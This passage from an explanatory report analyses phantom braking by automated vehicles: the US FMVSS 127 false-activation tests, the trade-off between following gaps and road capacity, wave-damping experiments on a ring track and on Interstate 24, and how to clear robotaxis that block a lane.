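A driver can shorten the braking by pressing the accelerator. In the running example, if the misled vehicle brakes for one second instead of two, its delay falls by about three quarters, from about 1.2 seconds to 0.3. The vehicle slows by 3.35 m/s and ends up 7 metres behind where it would have been, instead of 29, so the next driver can absorb the whole slowdown with 7 metres of spare gap. Software that drops a phantom after one second has the same effect.

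Tesla drivers usually cancelled the braking, but the 2022 software updates are a more likely reason for the later fall in reports. Letting the driver cancel braking works only if someone in the car is watching the road, so it does not help an empty robotaxi. A driver who has not noticed a real hazard could also cancel necessary braking.

### The US emergency-braking rule

A US rule limits needless emergency braking, but only in two situations. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and other light vehicles, mainly so that they stop for vehicles and pedestrians. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the automatic braking must work at speeds up to 145 km/h (90 mph), and the tests include avoiding a stationary car from up to 80 km/h without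 the driver's help.

Both false-activation tests take place in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover holes during roadworks, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 mm thick. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The automatic braking must not add 0.25 g (2.45 m/s²) or more to any braking the driver does in either test.

The braking in the running example, at 3.35 m/s², would fail this test if it happened there. But the rule limits how hard the car brakes, not how long. A car that warned its driver 111 metres before the plate and then braked at a steady 2.4 m/s² would stop unnecessarily, in about 103 metres, without exceeding the limit.

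Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, wanted a limit of zero. NHTSA replied that small decelerations are hard to separate from wind and tyre drag, and that those below 0.25 g were unlikely to cause a crash. That is reasonable for a brief slowdown in ordinary traffic, but in the tightly spaced line above, a full stop at 0.25 g still ends in a crash at the twelfth follower.

Trade associations for carmakers and parts suppliers objected that two scenarios provide little information about needless braking on real roads. NHTSA accepted that its tests can't cover every case but kept them as a minimum, to stop known faults from coming back. It also agreed that the bends and turns in the equivalent United Nations regulation were relevant, but left them out. The test conditions also exclude overhead signs, bridges and gantries, so a car could pass both tests and still brake for the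 shadow of a bridge.

NHTSA considered making cars record any emergency braking that cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. Bosch, a parts maker, argued that such recorders cannot determine whether the braking was reasonable, and Volkswagen said that judging this would usually require camera images, which most current cars can't store. NHTSA dropped the idea. Such records would have captured emergency braking as strong as that in the running example, where the car loses 24 km/h, and given researchers the speed profiles they now lack.

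The rule gives drivers little ability to switch the system off. Carmakers may fit an off switch only in police vehicles, with exceptions for modes such as towing, and the system must normally return to its default setting each time the vehicle starts. A driver whose car keeps braking for no reason therefore has to rely on the carmaker to fix it.

Carmakers don't have to comply yet. NHTSA made small changes to the warning signals and a pedestrian test in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), and the deadline for large manufacturers is still 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving it to 1 September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light.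 NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and its risks, so the two tests could still change. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

### More room and a stronger response behind

If every driver in the collision example keeps a 1.5-second gap instead of 1.2, nobody crashes, but the longer gaps reduce road capacity. The table gives the most vehicles a lane could carry at 25 m/s, assuming 5-metre cars and 2 metres added to each gap.

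| Time gap | Vehicles per hour in one lane | Loss compared with 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 2,430 | – |
| 1.5 s | 2,020 | 17% |
| 2.0 s | 1,580 | 35% |
| 4.6 s | 740 | 70% |

The gap in the last row would make the illustrative ACC line string stable, but it would reduce capacity too much for any busy road. The other capacity losses matter only when the road is nearly full. A lane that carries 1,500 vehicles an hour has room for 2-second gaps without delaying anyone, so an ACC system could lengthen its gap in moderate traffic and shorten it again at rush hour.

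A quarter of the cars could in principle protect the rest. If one car in four keeps a 2.4-second gap and the others keep 1.2 seconds, the average is again 1.5 seconds and the capacity is the same. Three ordinary drivers use up 0.9 seconds of the critical time and the fourth restores it, so the line doesn't crash as long as the cars with longer gaps are evenly spread. However, a 60-metre gap encourages other drivers to cut in.

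Makers can change how strongly ACC responds as well as how far back it stays, and a gentler response is not necessarily better. With a 1.5-second gap, the weak ACC car from the running example needs its response to relative speed, $k_2$, to rise from 0.10 to 0.65 to be string stable. When the car ahead suddenly loses 6.7 m/s, it would then brake at 4.4 m/s² instead of 0.7, which passengers would feel. The stronger response also passes on more of the car's own measurement errors. If the sensor misreads the relative speed by 0.5 m/s, the false acceleration is 0.33 m/s² instead of 0.05. A response strong enough to stop waves therefore needs a more accurate speed measurement.

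### Emergency brakes in the following cars

FMVSS 127 should also help the cars behind a misled vehicle, because it tests whether a car can avoid one that brakes in front of it. In the test, both cars start at 50 or 80 km/h, 12 to 40 metres apart, and the leader brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g (2.9 to 4.9 m/s²). In the collision example, only the first two followers are behind a car that brakes no harder than that. The third follows a car braking at 5.0 m/s², and the sixth follows one braking at 7.7 m/s². A car that passes the test may also avoid a collision in those positions, but the test doesn't show that it would.

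The test should push makers towards earlier braking. If two cars are travelling 30 metres apart at 80 km/h and the leader brakes at 0.5 g, a system that waits until time-to-collision falls to 1.2 seconds, as in the simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues, starts braking 2.5 seconds after the leader. It then needs to brake at about 10 m/s², roughly the limit of the tyres on the test surface. A system that reacts sooner has a margin, but it acts on less evidence, so it will brake needlessly more often unless its sensors improve. Emergency brakes in following cars can prevent pile-ups, but they also increase the number of cars that might start one.

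### One damping car on a ring

A car can also weaken a wave that other drivers created. In a wave, drivers speed up into the space ahead and then have to brake. A car that uses its gap as a buffer to hold the average speed of the traffic covers the same distance in the same time, and the drivers behind it have less to respond to.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around. They told drivers to follow the car ahead as they would in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened. Stop-and-go waves formed in every run without an outside cause, and the researchers then changed how one car drove.

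| How the controlled car chose its speed | Speed variation (standard deviation) | Fuel use | Sharp brakings per vehicle per km | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, given a target speed | −81% | −43% | 8.6 to 0.1 | +14% |
| Trained driver, given a target speed | −50% | −22% | 9.5 to 2.3 | +10% |
| Software, using only its own measurements | −55% | −28% | 9.7 to 2.5 | −2.5% |

When the controlled car in the first run went back to ordinary driving, the wave returned, which is good evidence that the car had been suppressing it. However, the percentages overstate the benefit over the whole run because they compare the wave with the best period under control. The 81% reduction came with a target of 7.5 m/s. When the target was raised to 8 m/s, faster than the traffic could go, a wave formed again. Returning to 7.5 m/s worked less well than it had the first time, cutting the variation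 by 66% and raising throughput by 6%.

Smoothing traffic is also easier on a ring than on a road. No driver can overtake the controlled car, so it meets every wave, and the traffic it smooths comes back around in front of it. The sharp braking in these runs came from the waves, and no car braked for an obstacle that was not there. The experiment shows that one car can weaken the waves that ordinary driving produces, at about 7 m/s, but it did not test whether one car can absorb phantom braking on a motorway.

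### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

The same researchers and their partners moved to a real road in November 2022, when the CIRCLES project put 100 cars with modified cruise control into traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Cameras on 40 poles recorded the vehicles over about four miles. A central computer estimated traffic conditions ahead and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network, and software in the car decided how to follow it safely (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*).

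The central computer would help little with a single phantom braking event. The commercial traffic data it used arrived about three minutes late and averaged speeds over stretches of roughly half a mile, while the running example lasts less than nine seconds. The test cars reported their speeds every second, but there were few of them. The software in each car therefore has to handle sudden slowdowns.

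*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct measurement of that software, taken from one of the 100 cars in one lane of four during the morning rush hour on 16 November. The controller calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. One kept the car able to stop if the vehicle ahead braked hard, one moved its speed towards a target, and one anticipated what the vehicle ahead would do next. Over 1.4 kilometres, the variance of speeds was 50% lower behind the car than ahead of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared after about 600 metres.

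The 50% is a reduction in variance, while the percentages from the ring are reductions in standard deviation. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only 29%, compared with 50% to 81% on the ring. The result also comes from one car on one morning, and traffic behind a car can differ from traffic ahead of it for other reasons. It is encouraging evidence that a single car can calm a few hundred metres of dense traffic, but a weak basis for predicting by how much.

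The test also produced perception errors, because the front sensor sometimes lost the car ahead on slopes and bends. The controller then overestimated the gap and could speed up far too much. Hayat and colleagues saw this happen several times and had to add a rule for handling a lost signal.

Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page reports that the whole fleet of controlled cars, at about 5% of the traffic, smoothed waves and cut fuel use for all vehicles. The fuel result depends heavily on models that convert speeds into consumption, as *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) acknowledges. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses data from the same cameras, but it bases its estimate on more than 500,000 virtual trips through recorded traffic, so it estimates the potential savings from smoothing rather than the savings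 the 100 cars achieved.

In the running example, a damping car needs 29 metres of spare gap to end the slowdown by itself. If one car in twenty kept that much spare gap, a lane at 1.5-second gaps would lose about 3% of its capacity. The slowdown would still pass through 19 ordinary cars on average before it reached a damping car, and any of them could crash first. Damping cars therefore help against waves but offer little protection to the drivers closest to the misled vehicle.

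### Getting a stopped car out of the way

On the two-lane road used earlier, a ten-minute blockage causes 58 vehicle-hours of delay and a one-minute blockage only 0.6, so a car that can roll to the shoulder within a minute avoids almost all of the delay. But a car that is no longer detecting its surroundings reliably may be unable to change lanes safely, and a slow move into another lane can end in a pile-up, as it did on the Bay Bridge. Stopping in the lane may be the safer choice until a person has checked the view from the car's cameras.

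Remote assistance provides that person, and it works well as long as few cars need help at once. If ten workers each take a minute per request, they can handle 600 requests an hour. If each of the 829 cars that Waymo had in the affected part of San Francisco during the power cut sent one request within an hour, 229 would still be waiting at the end of it, and the last would wait another 23 minutes. Staffing for the worst evening is expensive. A cheaper safeguard is software that moves the car to the kerb, where it can do so safely, if no answer comes within a minute or so.

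Cities can also set time limits, but a single limit suits some roads much better than others. A 30-minute limit would be harmless on an empty street at night, but on the two-lane road above it would allow 520 vehicle-hours of delay. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, lets police send a robotaxi company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. It also lets emergency officials tell the company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct them to leave or avoid it. The bill's main provisions apply from July 2026. The two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction, so a car that cannot move may still block a fire engine for much longer.

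### Which measure for which outcome

**Traffic waves.** When one car is misled, ending its braking sooner helps most, because halving the braking time cuts the room that the drivers behind need from 29 metres to 7. In a line of cars using adaptive cruise control, a stronger response to relative speed is the better choice, because these cars also amplify ordinary braking. Cars designed to damp traffic waves could have a similar effect among human drivers, but there is still little evidence from open roads.

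Longer gaps between vehicles do the most to prevent collisions. They also protect drivers when the car ahead stops for a real obstacle, and they don't require anyone to work out whether the obstacle exists. Where traffic is too heavy for longer gaps, the next best choice is to limit the automated vehicle's braking until the object is confirmed, although the vehicle then takes longer to stop when the object is real.

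When an automated vehicle blocks a lane, moving it out of the way matters far more than anything the drivers behind can do. On a street with no shoulder, this takes prompt remote help, and a nearby crew for the few cars that remote help can't move.
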